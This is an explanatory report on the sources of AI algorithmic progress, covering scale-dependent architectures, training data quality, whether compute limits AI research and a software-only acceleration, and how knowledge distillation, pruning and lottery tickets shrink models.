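Scale-dependence also makes the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline architecture. Suppose a developer adopts mixture-of-experts once and then changes nothing except training compute, which grows about 4.2× a year. The developer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. If the gain from mixture-of-experts doesn't depend on scale, efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every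 token, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

Both measurements are correct. The first gives the saving compared with a method that developers abandoned years ago. Someone who wants to know how fast efficiency would rise if compute stopped growing needs the second, because the developer in the example would then make no further progress.

Forethought shows how much this matters using figures from the paper's earlier version. With training compute growing as it actually did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that smaller gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

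This strengthens the case that compute limited progress. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, much of the measured efficiency gain would not have happened, so splitting past progress between compute and algorithms understates the total effect of compute. But this doesn't show that compute was the binding constraint in 2017, because the transformer didn't exist until that year and made a large difference even at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

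The source of these gains matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposal that Forethought discusses would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would steadily weaken the cap. If most of that fall depended on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer than its designers expect. But Forethought warns that past rates may be a poor guide to the future, since each new scale could make different improvements available.

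All of this concerns pre-training loss. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning for reasoning models probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it, and very small models solve too few. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

### How much came from better text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they couldn't measure the contribution of better text. An experiment from September 2026 varied text and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one publicly documented recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is drawn from scrapes of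 the whole web, with a classifier selecting text likely to improve a model.

The experimenters trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss can't be usefully compared between models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

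The experimenters concluded that the text and recipe improvements are mostly independent, because adding a text effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at a slightly smaller budget. But independent gains should multiply to about 44-fold over six years, while their estimate for changing both together is 1.57× a year, or only about 15-fold. By that measure the gains overlap a great deal, and someone who already had the 2025 text would have gained little from the 2025 recipe.

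Training text seems to have limited small models more than model design did. It is less clear that this holds for large models. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and the experimenters think that much of the work on model design served to make very large runs possible, a benefit that a small test can't detect. They also tuned only some of the training settings and ran most combinations in the grid only once.

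The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based text, probably because the tests contain mostly ordinary English questions. Li and colleagues (2024), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, compared web collections using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. They claimed a tenfold gain for their own collection, but most of the common ones differed by no more than a factor of three.

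Gains from filtering text probably shrink as models grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3%, 10% or 30% of a web collection, or on all of it. The strictest filter gave the highest scores at small compute budgets, and looser filters overtook it as compute increased. Larger models seem able to learn from varied but noisy text that would mostly hinder small ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough compute and limited text, not filtering at all can work best. A better filter can therefore replace some compute, but it helps most when developers have little compute.

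Even the full 15-fold gain is small compared with the growth in compute. The compute used for the largest language-model runs grew about 5× a year over roughly the same period, or more than 15,000-fold in six years.

### The case that most progress was data progress

Filtering web pages is only one way to improve training data. Ho thinks the best argument that data matters comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic (model-written) text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Developers also pay a great deal for data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

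Ho also finds it hard to see how algorithms alone could explain the fastest estimates of progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, Ho's own best guess for the overall rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between them, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen3 is much more capable than Meta's Llama 2, even though the two have very similar designs. Qwen3's training text was much closer to the mathematics, code and knowledge questions in common tests, but there was also far more of it, so better data can't explain the whole difference.

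Data may explain recent progress better than algorithms that help more at larger scales do. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, whereas such algorithms need larger training runs to produce a gain. As with GPT-5, this suggests that training compute was not the binding constraint, though compute overall may still have been.

The argument from data has weaknesses too. Training for benchmarks can inflate measured progress, though Ho expects this effect to be modest because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. He also points out that some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on another model's answers still found very fast progress.

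The scale-dependent explanation and the data explanation are compatible because they explain different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, as Ho's 2024 study did. Training on better-chosen text may barely improve these predictions but greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions. Most of the improvement in loss may have come from two scale-dependent changes, and much of the improvement on benchmarks from data.

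Some commenters on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reject the distinction between data and algorithms. One argues that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms, and counts AlphaGo Zero's training by self-play as a purely algorithmic advance. Another points out that a program, not a person, filtered the educational web pages in nanochat's training text. The value of data can also depend on algorithms, since practice problems for reinforcement learning were of little use for training language models until developers had a method that could learn from them.

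In judging whether compute limited progress, the label matters less than the resources needed to produce the data. Filtering the web requires a good idea of what to keep and a classifier that uses fairly little compute, but web text is finite, and a filter can only select from what exists. Expert-written problems require money and skilled labor rather than chips. Synthetic text requires inference compute, often on a model larger than the one being trained on it.

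## Whether research on algorithms itself needs compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute that training needs, but researchers find them by running experiments, which need compute too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Developers clearly find experiments worth paying for, but it is harder to tell whether they could manage with far fewer if they had more or better researchers.

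### How far researchers can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research:

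F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). As σ approaches zero, compute and labour can no longer replace each other, as in a laboratory where every experiment needs one idea and one month on the cluster.

Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, γ is 0.5, and labour then rises 10-fold while compute stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. With σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

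| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 5/6 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | No ceiling |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 2.4 with 10 times the labour, and by a factor of more than 100 with 1,000 times the labour. A rough estimate of σ is therefore good enough to predict the effect of a hiring spree, but not the effect of millions of AI systems doing research. The results also depend on γ, the weight given to compute. Epoch AI puts compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, and with γ = 2/3 and σ = 1, ten times the labour gives only 2.2 times the effort.

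### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean researchers can replace compute quite easily.

They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute. The largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers can't make up for running fewer experiments.

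Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This weakens the second estimate most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends on how headcounts changed with prices. Those headcounts include operations and product staff.

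### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of FLOP. Many of these nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

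The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One H100 could do that in about 28 hours, for $42 at the price and efficiency that MIT FutureTech assumed. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

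The count may understate how much compute the research took. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other groups often do the compute-intensive work of testing a method at scale. Barnett also had no access to unpublished innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute may have used more than they needed.

Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the compute used grew about 2.5× a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 5× a year, so published experiments have been shrinking relative to those runs, even though they are getting bigger in absolute terms. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, more than it took to train Chinchilla.

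### Whether the best ideas need the most compute

Half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, their term for scale-dependent improvements. From published results, they estimate compute-equivalent gains for three innovations they class as compute-dependent: 20× to 50× for the transformer, 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. Their estimates for compute-independent innovations are much smaller, at about 1.7× each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network.

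Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models with nanoGPT, an open program for training GPT-2-style models. They added one method at a time and counted how many training steps the model needed to match the baseline's final loss.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
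| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a trained model is running. FlashAttention moves less data around the chip, which cut the larger model's training time by a third but saves hardly any FLOP.

The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as expected, but neither beat the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods roughly halved when the model doubled in size, although methods that help equally at every scale should keep their gain. One of the published numbers also looks wrong, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.418 against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1. The experiments left out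 mixture-of-experts and the transformer's advantage over older designs, the two largest gains on the list.

Henry Josephson, one of the paper's authors, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), arguing that the largest advances, worth 10× to 50× or more, needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, compute limits the discovery of the most valuable algorithms as well as their use.

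But a method that is most valuable at large scale can still take little compute to discover. The transformer beat the best earlier system for translating English into German after a training run of only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute the earlier system used. Chinchilla's correction supports Josephson's argument better, because it made little difference in small training runs. His argument also holds for methods that look useless in small models, since a researcher with little compute would probably abandon them.

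DeepSeek-V3 is evidence both for and against the claim that research on algorithms needs compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. DeepSeek did this despite export controls on advanced chips, but Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale.

### Would compute stop a software-only acceleration?

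If AI systems take over AI research, they could find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and this cycle could repeat without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines the objection that a shortage of compute would stop this process.

The objection is that researchers can't tell which ideas work without running experiments, and a fixed number of chips limits how many they can run. Extra researchers can improve the experiments, but only up to a point. New ideas also get harder to find, so each discovery takes more experiments than the last, and progress eventually slows.

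Critics quantify this using estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. At that value, if labour and compute have equal weights, even unlimited AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only five- or sixfold. Other economic estimates put the ceiling between 2× and about 100×.

Davidson replies that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A critic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson thinks researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments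 the world could run fell.

Josephson accepts that point but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The evidence is also ambiguous, because if most of the measured progress came from scale-dependent improvements, larger training runs could have kept the rate up even while a shortage of experiments slowed the search for new ideas.

Better researchers could also save compute by designing experiments well and stopping unpromising ones early. Davidson expects much larger savings from this than a factory could get from better planning. He also thinks some improvements need few experiments, such as better software around an existing model. Only one of these routes would have to work for the acceleration to happen. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much compute would be saved.

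His case against borrowing σ from manufacturing is more convincing. Those estimates typically come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas the forecast involves changes of many orders of magnitude. They are also based on the number of workers, not on how clever or fast those workers are. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, possibly because firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful.

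Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10× implausible, because an unlimited number of researchers could do so much. He bases this mostly on his own judgment and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a critic could accept a low ceiling.

He estimates that σ is most likely between 5/6 and 1, so compute would matter little at first and a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He thinks an acceleration that large probably won't happen, but he rejects the argument that compute rules it out.

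### Would larger training runs reveal new ideas?

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms give reasons to expect either outcome. If new methods become useful only as training runs grow, researchers with a fixed amount of compute will gradually run out of improvements to find at that scale. Larger runs also make good methods easier to recognize, so extra compute can partly replace good judgment. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. But if an acceleration began when training runs were much larger, researchers might find many improvements that are out of reach today.

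Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. History can't show how well that would work, because compute has never stopped growing for long.

### AI-assisted research in 2026

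Developers report large gains from using AI in their own research, but outsiders haven't verified them. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. None of these figures directly measures how fast the company finds better algorithms.

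OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This complicates the distinction between labour and compute, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without extra inputs. They measured ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying training efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. They also assumed that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

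Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that interval, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate too high and labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each additional point to grow.

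In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' budget covered GPU time as well as the cost of running the AI, so they seem to have run short of good ideas before compute.

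METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. About half of Tadepalli's simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration, but they don't help answer this question because they leave out limits on experiment compute.

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that answering the question requires experiments, and that more theory and historical data would add little. One option is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, perhaps using AI agents to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. But testing whether discoveries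 from small experiments still work at frontier scale would require a training run of that size, which very few organizations can afford.

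## How distillation works

Better designs and better text reduce the compute needed to train a model from scratch. A developer who already has a capable model can also train a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model might keep most of the large model's abilities, because a network may need to be large to find a good solution but not to store and use it.

### From model compression to distillation

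*Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) set out the basic method. The most accurate prediction programs of the time were often ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of models, but they needed too much memory and time for uses such as hearing aids. Buciluǎ and colleagues ran unlabelled data through an ensemble and trained a single small model to reproduce the ensemble's outputs.

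*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that some small neural networks distilled from an ensemble had a thousandth as many parameters and were often just as accurate. Ensembles are highly redundant because their members all learn much the same thing, so this result is a poor guide to how far a single large network can shrink.

Ba and Caruana used the same approach to train networks with one hidden layer to imitate deeper ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean then generalized the method and called it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They suggested that people had neglected the idea because they equated a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which a network of a different shape can't copy. If the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, another network can learn it from examples.

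### The distillation loss, step by step

A network that classifies images first gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

Here z_i is the score for answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The temperature, τ, is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the teacher scores a photograph of a BMW 4 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At τ = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 63.0 gives the probabilities. Setting τ = 2 halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, so the exponentials become 7.4, 2.7 and 1.

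| Target | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at τ = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher at τ = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The correct label identifies the image only as a car, while the teacher's probabilities (the soft targets) also indicate that the car looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. The higher temperature gives the two wrong answers together a third of the total probability, so they influence training more.

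Cross-entropy measures how far the student's probabilities, p, are from the teacher's, q:

H(q, p) = −Σ_i q_i × ln p_i

Consider one student that copies the teacher's scores exactly, and another that swaps the scores for the truck and the carrot.

| Student's scores | Loss on correct label | Loss on soft targets, τ = 1 | Loss on soft targets, τ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
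| 4, 0, 2 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Training on the correct label alone can't distinguish these two students, because both give "car" a probability of 0.87. The soft targets penalize the second student. (The first student's loss isn't zero because the teacher itself is unsure. What matters is the difference between the rows.)

The full loss usually combines both kinds of target:

L = α × H(correct label, student at τ = 1) + (1 − α) × τ² × H(teacher at τ, student at τ)

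The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the correct label counts. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving it much less weight than the soft targets. The factor τ² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the soft targets' adjustments to the student by a factor of roughly τ². With this correction, swapping the truck and the carrot adds about 0.62 to the student's loss at τ = 2, three times as much as at τ = 1. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

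Temperature matters most when the teacher is very confident. In an example from Ba and Caruana, scores of 30, 20 and 10 give the top answer a probability above 0.9999, so a student would learn almost nothing about the other two. At a temperature of 10, the same scores give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ba and Caruana instead trained the student to match the scores themselves, which Hinton and colleagues showed is nearly the same as distillation at a very high temperature.

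But when Hinton and colleagues used a tiny student with 30 neurons per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. A student that small can't learn everything, and it may do better to ignore the answers to which the teacher assigns the lowest probabilities.

### How much soft targets help

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on the MNIST digits. Their teacher network made 67 mistakes on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

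This is less compression than it sounds, because the student had a little over half as many parameters as the teacher. The comparison also favors distillation, because the teacher trained with dropout and slightly shifted images, while the small network trained with neither. Training the small network with them directly would probably have removed some of its mistakes too. Still, the student learned much of what the teacher had learned from shifted images without seeing any itself.

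In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They chose the size of this correction using the test set, which inflates the second figure. The student could recognize 3s because the soft targets for images of other digits showed how much each image resembled a 3.

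Soft targets can also reduce the amount of data a student needs. The slides *Dark knowledge*, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, describe a speech-recognition teacher that classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly. A new model trained on 3% of the data reached 57.0% with the teacher's soft targets, but only 44.5% without them. However, the teacher was trained on the full dataset.

### Variants for language models

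A language model's possible answers are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the teacher can provide new soft targets at every position in a text. Developers often can't see the teacher's probabilities, so there are several variants of distillation.

| Variant | What the developer needs from the teacher | What the student learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft targets | Probabilities for all possible next tokens | How likely each alternative is |
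| Generated text | Written answers | Which tokens the teacher chose |
| Reasoning traces | Written answers with the intermediate steps | A route to each answer |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text that the student wrote | How to continue from its own choices, including mistakes |
| Distillation during pretraining | Probabilities for a huge amount of ordinary text | General prediction of text |

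Getting soft targets usually requires the teacher's weights or a service that returns the teacher's probabilities. In the standard method, the teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens.

Training on generated text has neither requirement. Kim and Rush developed it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to calculate them all. So they had the teacher translate each sentence in the training data, kept the best translation a limited search could find, and trained the student on those translations. This improved English-to-German translation by up to 4 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point score, according to *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

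*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) points out that this is equivalent to distilling whole sentences at a temperature close to zero. All the probability goes to one sentence, so the student learns nothing about the alternatives. A developer can recover some of that information by collecting many different answers to the same question, but this takes more inference compute.

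Reasoning traces are text in which the teacher writes out its intermediate steps as well as its answer. A student trained only on final answers has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step, whereas a trace breaks the problem into smaller ones. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's output probabilities, but the teacher's owner has to let users see the intermediate steps.

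These text-based methods share a weakness. The student learns from text the teacher wrote, but later has to continue from text it wrote itself. Suppose a student goes wrong at 0.1% of steps, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong because the text so far is now unlike what the student trained on. In a 100-step answer, it would get about 5 steps wrong on average. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, the average would be 0.1.

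On-policy distillation tries to fix this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, including after a mistake. Song and Zheng (2026) caution in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when continuing from a student's error. If the developer can see only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose, the student may learn that its choice was bad without learning what to write instead.

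In some versions of distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student rather than a larger model. Developers show the copy the correct solution, so it can give better guidance. This may improve the student, but it doesn't make the student smaller.

The choice of loss also matters when a student is too small to match its teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two very different answers the same high probability. The cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes a student that gives either one a low probability, so a student that can't represent both separately may spread its probability over both and over the poor answers in between. Many on-policy methods use a reversed version of the loss, which penalizes the student for producing answers to which the teacher gives a low probability. The student then tends to learn one good answer and drop the other.

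When developers distil during pretraining, the teacher provides soft targets for ordinary text, so it must process every token the student trains on. Studies of this variant have produced scaling laws for distillation and found a capacity gap, where a stronger teacher produces a worse student.

### Pruning, quantization and synthetic data

Like distillation, pruning and quantization reduce the computing resources needed to run a trained model. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least and usually retrains the rest. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

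Quantization and pruning both start from the large model's own weights, so only someone who has those weights can use them. A distilled student can have a completely different design and start from random weights. Quantization makes each operation less demanding but leaves the number of parameters and operations unchanged. Pruning reduces the number of operations in theory, but GPUs work best on full grids of numbers and can't easily skip scattered missing weights.

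Developers often combine pruning with distillation, as Nvidia did for Minitron 4B.

The boundary between distillation and synthetic data is less clear. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, notes that training on a teacher's translations can also count as data augmentation, because the teacher is creating more training data. But synthetic data doesn't have to come from a better model. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics problems, keep only the solutions that a program confirms are correct, and train the same model on those. The checking adds information that the model didn't have, so the model can improve.

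### Does learning need a larger network than the solution does?

If a small network can learn a function from a large network but not from the original data, then the small network was big enough to represent the function, but training on the original data did not find it. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned function is not the same as the size of the network best suited to learning it.

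The main evidence comes from TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech used to test how well networks identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The teacher was an ensemble of nine networks. A shallow network here has one nonlinear hidden layer, and a deep one has three or more.

| Network | Parameters | Learned from | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 12 million | Correct labels | 23.1% |
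| Shallow | 12 million | Teacher's scores | 21.6% |
| Deep | 12 million | Correct labels | 21.9% |
| Shallow | 180 million | Correct labels | 23.6% |
| Shallow | 180 million | Teacher's scores | 20.0% |
| Deep, convolutional | 13 million | Correct labels | 19.5% |
| Teacher | 125 million | Correct labels | 18.5% |

When trained on the teacher's scores instead of labels, the small shallow network matched a deep network of the same size, even though the recordings were the same as before. The large shallow network improved even more. Its extra parameters hadn't helped when it was trained on labels, so the training method must have limited its performance.

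This is good evidence that ordinary training can miss solutions a network can represent, but weaker evidence that small networks can replace large ones. The 12-million-parameter student still made noticeably more errors than its teacher. It also did worse than the convolutional network, which was about the same size and had no teacher, so a better design helped more than distillation.

The result also doesn't carry over well to images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Ba and Caruana's shallow student needed 30 times as many parameters as a single deep teacher and was still less accurate. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with better teachers and a thorough search for the best training settings. Distillation improved the shallow students, but those similar in size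 to the teacher needed several convolutional layers to be about as accurate. So a student can do without some of its teacher's structure, but the amount depends on the task.

#### Lottery tickets

Pruning raises the same question. It can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without reducing accuracy, but a network that starts out that small usually learns less well. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggested that the weights' starting values explain this difference. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained the smaller network.

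On MNIST, a network pruned to 21% of its weights learned faster than the full network and was at least as accurate. Even when pruned to 3.6%, it did about as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the remaining weights new random starting values, the small networks learned more slowly and were less accurate. They called the successful small networks "winning tickets".

This goes further than Ba and Caruana's result, because the small network learned from the original data without a teacher. But Frankle and Carbin had to train the large network first to find out which weights to keep. They removed about 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so getting down to 21% of the original weights took seven rounds of training. The method therefore shows that the small network could be trained with less compute, but finding that network still takes a lot of compute.

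Frankle and Carbin also suggested that large networks may be easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets, though they described this as an untested conjecture. Their experiments used small image-recognition networks, and *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) reports that the original procedure fails in harder settings, which led researchers to develop variants. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems. The hypothesis is therefore a plausible explanation for why large networks help, but weak evidence about language models.

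#### A theory of distillation

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) mathematically compares distillation with learning from scratch. Someone learning from scratch sees examples with correct answers, while someone distilling has the complete source model, including its weights, and needs examples only to find out which inputs are common in practice.

He proves that if every model in one class has an arbitrarily close match in another, the number of examples needed to distil is at most proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the acceptable rate of disagreement between the two models and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If both are 1%, the bound is about 460 examples times some constant. It doesn't depend on how large or complicated the models are.

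This is weaker support for distillation than it sounds, because the proof assumes that a close match exists, which is the point in dispute. The proof also doesn't provide an efficient way to find the match, so the search could take an enormous amount of compute. If no perfect match exists and the aim is to find the best available one, distillation may need many more examples, and in some cases no finite number is enough.

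Boix-Adserà gives an efficient algorithm for one special case. It can extract a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) from a neural network that has in effect learned one, provided the network's internal values represent the tree's steps in a simple way. He doesn't expect arbitrary neural networks to have useful simpler versions. Whether a model can shrink depends on the structure of what it has learned, and nobody knows how much of the structure that allows shrinking is present in large language models.

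### Students that fail to match their teachers

Distillation may not produce a student that matches its teacher perfectly, even when such a match is possible. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same design and size as the teacher, so that it could match the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights.

With a small network on MNIST, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images. Agreement stayed below 80% with a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs. When the teacher was an ensemble, agreement reached 86% at best, after many changes to the training images. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so a good part of the agreement came from both models being right.

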